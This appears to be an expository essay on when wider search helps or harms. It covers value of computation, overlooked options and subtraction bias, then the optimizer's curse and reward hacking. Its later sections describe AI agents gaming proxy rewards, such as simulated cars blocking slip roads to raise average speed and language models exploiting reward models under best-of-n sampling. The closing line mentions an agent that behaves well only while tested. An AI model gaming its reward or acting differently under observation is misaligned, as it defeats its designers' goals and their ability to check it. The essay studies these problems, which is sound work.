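Suppose the learner rates one course at 60 and another at 55. An hour of reading reviews would change her rating of the second course to 75 or 35, with equal probability. Half the time she would switch and expect 75, and otherwise she would stay and expect 60, so the average after reading is 67.5. The hour improves her decision by 7.5, and if she values that hour at 3, the value of computation is 4.5. If the reviews could change her rating only to 58 or 52, she would choose the first course either way, so reading them would waste her time. Liu (1999) summarizes Russell and Wefald's chapter on the subject in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, and names these two reasons not to compute: the time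 is worth more than the gain, or the result can't change the decision.

Calculating the value of an hour's thought also takes thought. The agent could first ask whether that calculation is worth doing, and so on without end. Simon made a similar objection when economists tried to include the cost of search in their formula. Designers usually stop the regress with a rough estimate, such as the value of the next computation considered on its own.

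A shortcut like this can stop an agent too early. Suppose one course is worth 60 and another seems worth 50, but the learner could ask two questions about the second course. Each answer would raise or lower her estimate by 9. One good answer would bring it only to 59, so neither question seems worth asking by itself. But two good answers, which have a probability of one in four, would bring it to 68, which is 8 more than the first course is worth. The chance to ask both is therefore worth 8 × 0.25 = 2. If each question takes effort worth 0.5, and she asks the second only after a good answer to the first, her expected effort is 0.75. That is less than 2, so she should ask the first question, but an agent that evaluates one question at a time never would.

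Another approach is to work out in advance when thinking is worthwhile. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a training reward based on the value of computation, so that a model learns to balance its performance against the computation it uses to answer. People can also adopt rules, such as spending an hour on any decision that will affect every evening for a year. Someone still has to choose the rule, but can then apply it to many decisions.

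### Options nobody has thought of

Weitzman's rule applies only when Pandora can see all her boxes, so it doesn't cover the most severe kind of fixation. The learner can't calculate a reservation value for an exchange with her colleague if the idea has never occurred to her. Decision theorists call this condition *unawareness*, to distinguish it from ordinary uncertainty, in which an agent knows the possibilities but not which of them is true.

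The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 for what an agent should believe after it becomes aware of something new. Suppose the learner thinks that her slow progress is due either to too little practice (60%) or to a poor app (40%). Then a friend suggests a third explanation, that she never has to form her own sentences. She gives this a probability of 20%. Karni and Vierø's rule says that she should divide the remaining 80% in the same ratio as before:

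$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(A)}{P_{\text{new}}(B)} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(A)}{P_{\text{old}}(B)}$$

She now assigns 48% to too little practice and 32% to a poor app. In this kind of updating, called *reverse Bayesianism*, adding a possibility keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the existing ones, just as ordinary Bayesian updating keeps the ratios between the remaining ones when a possibility is ruled out.

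The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that the ratio should sometimes change. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and you suspect an affair. Someone then points out that the two may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which you hadn't considered. This should make an affair seem less likely compared with an innocent friendship, because a party would innocently explain what made you suspicious.

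Rules for updating beliefs apply only after a discovery, but an agent deciding whether to search needs to estimate beforehand what it may be missing. Karni and Vierø's later work, from 2017, lets an agent assign a probability to consequences it can't yet describe, and a utility that expresses its attitude towards them. But the theory doesn't supply these numbers. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson note that people can't control what they are unaware of, but seem to learn when they are likely to have missed something.

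In practice, an agent can treat half an hour of looking for ideas as one of Pandora's boxes. If similar sessions have produced a better plan three times out of ten, and those plans were better by 25 points on average, another session is worth about 7.5 points before subtracting the value of the time spent. This estimate may be far too low if the earlier searches were poor. The chess players who kept looking at the squares around a familiar checkmate would have reported that they searched thoroughly and found nothing. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent may have no record to use.

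### Helping people list what they want

People can find options by recalling their goals. Someone who remembers that she wants to meet people as well as learn Spanish has a reason to think of a conversation group. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested how completely people can list what they want from an important decision. They asked business students to list their objectives for choosing a school, then to tick all that applied on a master list of 28 possible objectives. The students also marked which of these matched one they had already listed.

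The 62 students in the analysis ticked 13.6 objectives on average but had thought of only 6.0 of them, and 71% had missed at least one of their five most important objectives. In a second study, 63 students ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had written. Of these students, 35% had missed the objective they ranked first.

More time didn't solve the problem. In a third study, 28 students choosing a summer internship had a week to think, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult others. On average, they still missed 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. They rated the missed objectives 6.8 for importance on a nine-point scale, compared with 7.4 for those they had thought of.

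A master list may also persuade people that they care about things they would otherwise have ignored. The researchers added a made-up objective to the third study's ratings, and its low score of 2.9 suggests that students were rating carefully. But the made-up objective wasn't on the master list, so the researchers couldn't use it to test how readily students ticked boxes. Bond and colleagues also say they have no direct evidence that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions.

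Ralph Keeney is the main advocate of *value-focused thinking*, in which people work out what they want before comparing alternatives, then use their objectives to create new alternatives. In 1995 he interviewed 12 executives of the company that became Seagate Software. He let each person speak freely about their hopes for the firm, then asked about customers, shareholders, society and their own careers. Their combined list had 39 specific objectives, but the average executive had mentioned only 14. The group agreed that the full list described what the firm wanted to achieve. The interviews collected more objectives than any one executive would have offered, but there was no similar firm without interviews to compare this one with.

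*Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports three experiments on ways to help people produce fuller lists of objectives. People listed more objectives, with no loss of quality, when they were given category names, or when they were challenged to do better and warned that important objectives were missing. Showing them sample objectives helped less, as did the challenge without the warning. People who believe their list is complete have little reason to continue, and the warning removes that belief.

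### Reminding people that they can subtract

The psychologist Gabrielle Adams and colleagues reported in 2021 that people often overlook solutions that take something away. According to Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*, they gave 1,585 people eight kinds of problems that allowed either adding or removing things. In one task, which was to make a grid symmetrical, 73 of 94 participants added squares and only 18 removed them.

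To test whether people consider removing something and decide against it, researchers offered passers-by a dollar to stabilise a Lego roof that rested on a single block in one corner. Each extra piece cost ten cents. Removing the corner block was free and would let the roof rest on the wide pillar beneath. Among people told only the price of adding pieces, 40 of 98 removed the block, compared with 60 of 99 among those also told that removing pieces was free.

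UVA Today's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving, New UVA Study Finds That Less Is More*, an interview with the researchers, adds that people in both groups knew removal was free when quizzed. The reminder gave them no new information about the price, so it probably worked by bringing the option to mind. It may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. People who added bricks typically used three, so if everyone who didn't remove the block paid 30 cents, a reminder of a few words saved about six cents per person. In a grid task, practice also made people more likely to subtract, and distraction made them less likely to do so.

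Later findings are more mixed. FORRT's *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, a replication database entry, lists a 2022 replication by Fillon and colleagues as successful, with 1,155 additive ideas and 297 subtractive ones. Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024), in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, tested 58 adults in Sweden and the United States and 58 Swedish children. On the neutral grids, adults were about as likely to subtract as to add. In the Lego task, adding alone wasn't the dominant strategy, but adults who added, with or without also removing, clearly outnumbered those who only removed. Swedish adults subtracted more than Americans, but not on every task.

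Juvrud and colleagues suspected that the original Lego instructions favoured adding because they mentioned it first, but reversing the order for some participants made no difference. In a computer game they designed, a habit of subtracting appeared to be as persistent as a habit of adding. People who had opened several doors by removing blocks tended to remove a block at the next door, just as those who had practised adding tended to add.

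Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction on additive and subtractive...*, found that 57% of 588 people chose additive solutions to grid and text-editing problems, compared with 71% of 680 answers from GPT-4. When subtracting took less work, people added less often, while GPT-4 added more often. The human result for the grids is less certain because the researchers could use only 251 of 667 answers. Adding is a mistake only when subtracting would have been better, and in some of these problems the two took equal effort.

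### Developing several ideas before choosing

Reminders help when someone else already knows which option people are missing. In 2010, Steven Dow and colleagues tested a method that doesn't require that knowledge. They asked 33 novice designers to create web advertisements for a magazine. Some received criticism after every draft, while others made several different drafts before receiving criticism on all of them together. Both groups made the same number of drafts and received the same amount of feedback.

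Designers who worked on several drafts at once produced more varied ideas than those who worked on one at a time. Their finished advertisements also attracted more clicks online, and experts rated them more highly. One likely reason is that a designer who receives criticism of a single draft tries to repair it, whereas one who receives criticism of three can compare them and see what works. Both groups made the same number of drafts, so the wider search took almost no extra work. The same research group found a similar benefit in 2011 when designers shared several drafts with a partner, but this wasn't an independent replication, and the task was again to design web advertisements.

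Writers on practical rationality have proposed other methods, with less evidence. Yudkowsky's *The Third Alternative* (2007) considers parents who defend the story of Santa Claus because it gives children a sense of wonder. He argues that even if the story is better than nothing, it may not be the best way to inspire wonder, and watching a space shuttle launch might do so honestly. He recommends looking for a better alternative for five minutes by the clock, because otherwise people pause for a moment and conclude that they have searched. By Weitzman's reasoning, a search that short is worthwhile for a decision that matters, but Yudkowsky doesn't test how often it produces a better idea.

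Yudkowsky's *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions* (2007) recommends discussing a problem thoroughly before anyone suggests an answer. The advice comes from the psychologist Norman Maier, and Yudkowsky quotes an account of Maier's role-playing experiment from a book by Robyn Dawes. In the role-play, three workers of unequal ability take turns at three jobs. An expert says they could produce 20% more if each always did the job that best suited their ability, but the ablest worker would find that boring. Groups that began with solutions argued about productivity and boredom. Groups told to discuss the problem first were much more likely to find a compromise that raised output by 19%, in which the two ablest workers kept swapping jobs and the third stayed with the easiest one. Delaying proposals may help because the first proposal can keep people from considering others, though the evidence here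 is one experiment retold at second hand.

Raymond Arnold, who runs workshops on planning, uses the puzzle game *Baba Is You* to show people how confident they are in plans that fail. Players normally learn by moving objects around, but he asks them to write a complete plan first and estimate how likely each step is to work. Three junior AI safety researchers each decided that their level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true. Each gave their assumption a probability of about 70%, tried the plan and failed, then did much the same thing twice more. If the estimates had been accurate and independent, the chance of all nine attempts failing would have been about 1 in 50,000.

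Their reasoning left out solutions they hadn't thought of. If a player knows that the level has a solution and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is one she hasn't imagined, she can't consistently give her only idea a 70% chance of being right. But we can't tell how common this mistake is from three people chosen informally and playing a game that rewards unusual ideas. Some people in a later, more experienced group did better, and one solved the level on the first attempt. Arnold admits that he doesn't yet have a method that clearly improves people's long-term plans.

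### Too many options or too little time

An ideal searcher can't be harmed by an extra option that takes no effort to examine, because she can reject it. But real people may find a long list discouraging. In a 2000 study, the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a grocery shop, sometimes with 24 jams and sometimes with 6. The larger display attracted more shoppers, but only 3% of those who stopped there bought jam, compared with 30% of those who stopped at the smaller one. This became the best-known evidence for *choice overload*.

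Other studies suggest that the effect isn't general. Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments in 2010 and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between studies. In 2015 Alexander Chernev and colleagues found that large selections cause more trouble when options are hard to compare or people don't know what they want. These experiments mostly gave people ready-made selections. They are less relevant to someone who thinks of one extra plan and compares it with her current one than to a brainstorming session that ends with 50 ideas and no way of choosing between them.

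A more general objection is that searching takes time. In the example with a familiar method worth 60, one more look raises the expected payoff to 68. If the searcher has to wait for the result, and whatever she ends up with is discounted at an interest rate of 10%, that 68 is worth only 61.8 today. The gain from looking falls from 8 to 1.8, so a look that costs 2 is no longer worthwhile. Weitzman notes that the same formula can cover an investigation that might cause a disastrous accident and end the search.

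Delay matters less when the agent can keep using the familiar option while it searches. A handball player has to pass or shoot before the defence closes in, and someone with a job offer that expires on Friday may lose it by waiting for another. The language learner can keep practising on her app while she tries an evening with her colleague, so her trial needn't delay anything.

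## Why a wider search can do harm when a proxy scores the options

An evening with her colleague could help the language learner because she would judge it by how well she could talk. If she searched just as widely but judged every option by her streak, she might find that her nephew would do a lesson on her phone every day for pocket money. Doing the shortest lesson herself would give her a 0.95 chance of an unbroken streak and a 0.1 chance of holding a conversation. Paying her nephew would raise the first to 0.99 but reduce the second to almost zero. With a narrower search, she would at least have kept doing the lessons herself and learning a few words.

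Weitzman's rule assumes that opening a box reveals what the prize is worth, so it doesn't cover a searcher who sees only an imperfect score. When she examines more options, she finds better ones, but she also runs into more of the score's mistakes. Whether she gains overall depends on what those mistakes are like.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers people who estimate the value of every option and choose the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate, even if none of the estimates is biased.

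An example quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* has three options that are all worth exactly 0. The errors in the estimates follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so each estimate is right on average. But the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, because an option is more likely to come top when its error is positive. Someone who believes the highest estimate will therefore be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

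The chooser can be disappointed without having chosen badly, because these three options are equally good and picking any of them loses nothing. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results but kept the conclusion that disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

We can see what noise does to a wider search by letting the true values vary too. Suppose they follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors. If the true value is *X* and the error is *Z*, the expected true value of an option with score *s* is

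$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

Both variances are 1 here, so an option is worth half its score on average.

| Options examined | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner | Average value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The disappointment more than doubles between 10 options and 1,000, but the winner still gets better. Noise removes about 30% of what the search could have gained. The searcher should therefore stop sooner if looking takes time or money, but she has no reason to skip an extra option when looking takes neither.

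Someone who knows how noisy her estimates are can correct them with the same formula. According to a post on a statistics blog, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler do this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which uses the whole set of options to judge how far to trust each estimate. The correction lowers her expectations, but it can change her choice only if some estimates are noisier than others. For example, an unfamiliar plan with a score of 3 and an error variance of 3 has an expected value of 0.75. A familiar plan with a score of 2 and an error variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 1.6, so it is the better choice.

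### Rare mistakes at the top of the ranking

Noise of this kind can't make a wider search harmful, but a few badly overrated options can. Suppose that 999 options in 1,000 have exactly correct scores, and their true values are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The remaining one in 1,000 is faulty, with a score of 100 but a true value of 0.

If the searcher examines *n* options and picks the highest score, she gets a good result only if none of the *n* is faulty, which has a probability of $0.999^n$. In that case, the best of them is worth $100n/(n+1)$ on average. Her expected true value is therefore

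$$\frac{100\,n}{n+1}\times 0.999^{\,n}$$

| Options examined | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 91 | 90 |
| 31 | 97 | 94 |
| 100 | 99 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 37 |
| 3,000 | 100 | 5 |

Searching the first few options helps a great deal. After that, more sound options add little, but each extra option still has the same small chance of being faulty. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell that anything is wrong, because the average score keeps rising.

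If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of options is faulty, the best number to examine is roughly $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so to search ten times as widely, she would need a score with a hundredth as many faults. She should also stop sooner if faulty options do serious harm. If each one were worth −1,000 instead of 0, the best number to examine would fall from 31 to about 9, and examining 1,000 would give her an average of about −600.

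These losses depend on the faulty options getting the highest possible score. If they scored 95 instead, a search through 1,000 options would almost certainly find an accurately scored one that beat them, and the winner would be worth about 99.9 on average. Arbital's molecular smiley faces are more worrying because no accurately scored plan could match them.

### Searching with language models

Researchers have measured how wider search affects language models. In *best-of-n sampling*, a model writes *n* answers to the same prompt. A *reward model*, trained to predict which answers people prefer, then scores them and selects the one with the highest score.

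The best-known measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Asking people to judge all the answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels. The large model's score served as the goal and a small model's score as the proxy.

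As *n* increased, the goal score rose and then fell, closely following

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers away from what the language model would normally write. It is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The constant $\alpha$ describes how much selection helps at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the benefit wears off. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

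The goal score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. With the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is 1.00, at about 147 answers. The score is 0.83 with 10 answers, 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000. This decline is much gentler than in the example with faulty options because *d* grows very slowly, from 2.4 with 1,000 answers to only 3.2 with 60,000.

If the proxy's errors had been ordinary noise, the goal score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues attribute its fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model might keep favouring length even after it stopped helping. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that $\beta$ was smaller for larger reward models, which probably judge unfamiliar answers better.

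The experiment doesn't measure any difference between the large reward model and what people want. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model on purpose, and they warned against extrapolating the results to models that could.

In a later, larger experiment, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, 2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the goal and had a language model write 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest goal score each proxy could reach at any *n*. That peak rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where *M* is the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy's results almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that more data brings slowly diminishing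 gains.

Aouad and colleagues also derived a limit on the gain $\Delta$ from any method of selection:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the answers' true values, *K* is the KL divergence allowed, and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If *p* is 1, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. The derivation assumes that comparisons give information only about the answers compared. Real reward models can generalise to new answers, so this limit may not apply to them, although the measured peaks did follow the predicted pattern.

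A wider search doesn't always end in decline. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four ways the true reward can change as selection gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) relates the outcome to which answers are most common among the highest scores. If most of those answers are correct, best-of-*n* can keep improving, just as the searcher was safe when the faulty options scored only 95.

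Search does no harm when the scoring is right. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is the best choice for best-of-*n*, however large *n* is. But such a model can do worse than a less accurate one when developers use it to train the language model instead of to pick answers.

### Proxies that can never mislead

A designer might hope to find an imperfect proxy that is safe however hard an agent pursues it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examined when this is possible. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average total reward that a policy $\pi$, or way of behaving, earns under two reward functions. The two functions are *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

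$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

and *unhackable* if there are no such policies. With an unhackable proxy, a change that raises the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

In the researchers' example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the other two. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. It sometimes gives two sets the same score when the owner prefers one of them, but the definition allows that.

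This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic half the time. The proxy scores them 1 and 0.5, but they are worth 1 and 1.5 to the owner, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds in general. When the options are all possible policies, including those that make random choices, two reward functions are unhackable only if one rates all policies equally or both rank them identically. A proxy that rates all policies equally is useless, and one that ranks them as the true reward does already contains the designer's full ranking.

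Letting an agent choose randomly between policies can create options that the proxy ranks wrongly. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on the best and worst policies. A third policy is halfway from worst to best on the proxy's scale but only 30% of the way on the true reward's scale. An agent that follows the best policy with probability 0.4 and the worst with probability 0.6 is 40% of the way up on both scales. The proxy ranks this mixture below the third policy, but the true reward ranks it above. Such reversals are impossible only if the two scales agree about every policy.

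The theorem still holds if the agent considers only policies that come close to the best possible proxy reward, so excluding bad policies doesn't solve the problem. It also holds if the agent considers only policies that almost always choose the same action in a given state. But if the agent has a finite list of policies, at least two of which lead to different behaviour, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. This is why the robot's proxy was safe when each policy cleaned a fixed set of rooms. The designer would still need to know a lot about the true reward to find such a proxy.

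These theorems apply to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to rewards that depend only on the current state and action. More importantly, a proxy counts as hackable if it ranks just one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if no training process would ever find them. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that its proxy gives no credit for that. Their theorem rules out a guarantee against hacking for almost every proxy, but it doesn't measure how likely a particular proxy is to fail.

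### Proxies that work under ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a less demanding definition, which requires the proxy to correlate with the goal under some *base policy*, such as the way people already behave. Reward hacking happens when an agent pursues that proxy and gets less true reward than the base policy would have.

In one of their simulations, self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The goal is to shorten everyone's journey, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But cars trained only to raise average speed learned to block the slip roads. Traffic on the motorway moved faster, while the drivers behind them never reached their destinations. People almost never stop permanently on a slip road, so ordinary traffic had given the designer no reason to doubt the proxy.

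Laidlaw and colleagues calculated how far an agent can depart from the base policy before the correlation stops being a safeguard. Measure gains in standard deviations of reward under the base policy, and let *r* be the correlation between the two rewards there. Then

$$\text{true gain} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The *chi-squared divergence*, $\chi^2$, measures how much the agent's behaviour differs from the base policy, including the situations it gets into. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If only the divergence changes, to 4, the formula guarantees only that any true loss is at most 0.25.

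The divergence rises steeply when an agent does things the base policy rarely does. Suppose an agent does something 20% of the time. If the base policy does it 1% of the time, the divergence is 3.6. If the base policy does it once in 10,000 times, the divergence is about 400. The theorem doesn't apply if the agent does something the base policy never does, so it gives no guarantee about a completely new strategy, good or bad.

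### When limited ability helps

A more capable agent can move further from ordinary behaviour, so it may do more damage with the same proxy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, who also modelled an agent stuck one step short of its goal, formalise this concern in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). They consider an objective that the designer fixes in advance and that scores only outcomes, not how the agent brings them about.

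Marklund and colleagues start with a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network. It will probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. A vastly more capable robot that maximised an arbitrary reward could make the world uninhabitable for people. The researchers call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the performance of these two robots.

They then ask how much information the proxy $\hat r$ must contain about the true reward $r^*$ to keep a fully capable agent above that threshold. The answer is at least

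$$\frac{1}{p}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(v)\big)$$

bits. *V* is the threshold, and *v* is slightly above what an agent would achieve by optimising an unrelated reward. The second factor is the KL divergence between two weighted coins that come up heads with probabilities *V* and *v*, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The chance that a capable agent could bring about any given outcome is at most *p*. When *p* is small, the agent needs a long list of safe outcomes to fall back on, because it probably can't reach the first few.

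The requirement depends entirely on these inputs. If *V* is 0.5, *v* is 0.001 and *p* is one in a million, the designer needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger quantities, since describing a single outcome in full might take terabytes and a designer might have to describe millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem doesn't establish which figures are realistic.

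The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learned that a blackout on Monday is bad would learn nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. Human preferences are much more structured. In an extended version of the theorem, the agent can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement could still be enormous if all the outcomes in a group are about equally hard to reach. How well a real system would generalise remains the weakest point in applying either version.

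They also prove that a flawed proxy can be useful to an agent with limited ability. The agent chooses a distribution *P* over policies that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r] - d_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

where $P_0$ is an even mixture of the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the goal. A larger $\lambda$ makes the agent pursue the proxy harder. However little information the designer can convey, there is some proxy and some value of $\lambda$ with which the agent does better than $P_0$. The only condition is that some of the policies in that mixture can turn out better than others. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law".

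The example with faulty options follows the same pattern. A searcher with time to examine only 31 options gains a lot from the flawed score, but one who can examine 3,000 does worse than if she had chosen at random. Goldilocks' Law guarantees only that a suitable proxy and strength exist. It doesn't guarantee that the designer's own proxy will help, and it doesn't give the size of the gain or a way to find the right strength.

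Developers usually train an AI system for a limited time and then leave it unchanged while people use it. Such a system doesn't explicitly maximise a reward as it works, so the catastrophe theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when these systems are safe to future research. They also suggest letting an agent keep learning what people want while it works, which would remove the assumption of a fixed objective.

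### What the remedies give up

A searcher who sees only the scores can't tell where the peak is, so it can't know when to stop searching. In 2016 the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed an agent called a *quantilizer*. It takes options from a base distribution, such as what people might ordinarily do, ranks them by the proxy and chooses at random from the top fraction *q* instead of picking the highest score. No option can then become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

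In the example with faulty options, a quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% picks a faulty option 1% of the time. Its choice is worth 94 on average, about the same as picking the best of 31 options. Its advantage is that the risk stays at 1% however many options it examines. But over 100 independent choices, the chance of picking at least one faulty option is 63%, which would be unacceptable if a single fault were disastrous.

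The same limit applies to good options. Suppose people would try a certain plan once in 10,000 times. A quantilizer with *q* = 10% would choose it at most once in 1,000 times, even if the plan were worth more than all the others combined. The designer can raise this limit by making *q* smaller, but then harmful options also become more likely.

Another remedy is to subtract a penalty for departing from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties, with true rewards that were mostly negative, so a number closer to zero is better:

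| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, agents that optimized the proxy did much worse than the base policy. With the best penalty, they improved on the base policy in all three tasks. They achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in the traffic and insulin tasks but only 21% in the pandemic task, which suggests that the better pandemic policies were further from ordinary behaviour. These results are favourable because the researchers used the true reward to pick the best type and strength of penalty, which a designer who can't measure the true reward would have to guess.

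The effect of a penalty also depends on what it measures. Developers of language models usually penalise differences in individual actions. In the insulin task, an agent could give slightly less insulin than usual each time, and these seemingly small changes could add up until the patient's glucose was far outside the healthy range. Penalising unusual glucose levels as well as unusual doses worked much better. For chatbots that give a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. Gao and colleagues found that the usual KL penalty had the same effect on the goal score as stopping training early, though they warned that this might depend on their settings.

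A designer can also lower the scores of options that the evaluator is unsure about. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that an earlier method was so conservative that it rejected better answers that were only slightly unfamiliar, and proposes a milder correction called caution. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ordinary best-of-*n* got better and then worse as *n* grew, while best-of-*n* with caution kept improving. This result is encouraging, but many of the problems have similar solutions, so it can't show how the method would treat a good strategy unlike anything the evaluator has seen.

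A better evaluator avoids this trade-off because it can identify good options even when they are unfamiliar, but improving an evaluator takes a lot of resources. In the example with faulty options, reducing the faults from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 would let the searcher examine about 316 options instead of 31, but would raise her average result only from 94 to 99. The slow gains that Aouad and colleagues measured suggest that improving a reward model can also take a lot of data.

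Using the best evaluation only on the highest-scoring options may take less work. A search through 1,000 options finds one faulty option on average. If the searcher can test the highest-scoring option directly, discard it if it is worthless and move on to the next, she will need about two tests on average and end up with an option worth 99.9. Skalse and colleagues similarly recommend using a learned reward to develop an AI system's policy in a safe setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

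The test must catch the mistakes that the score misses. Checking the streak again wouldn't reveal the flaw in the nephew's lessons, but a ten-minute call to the in-laws would. Testing is much less useful for a plan that could do lasting damage the first time anyone tries it, or for an agent that behaves well only while someone is testing it.
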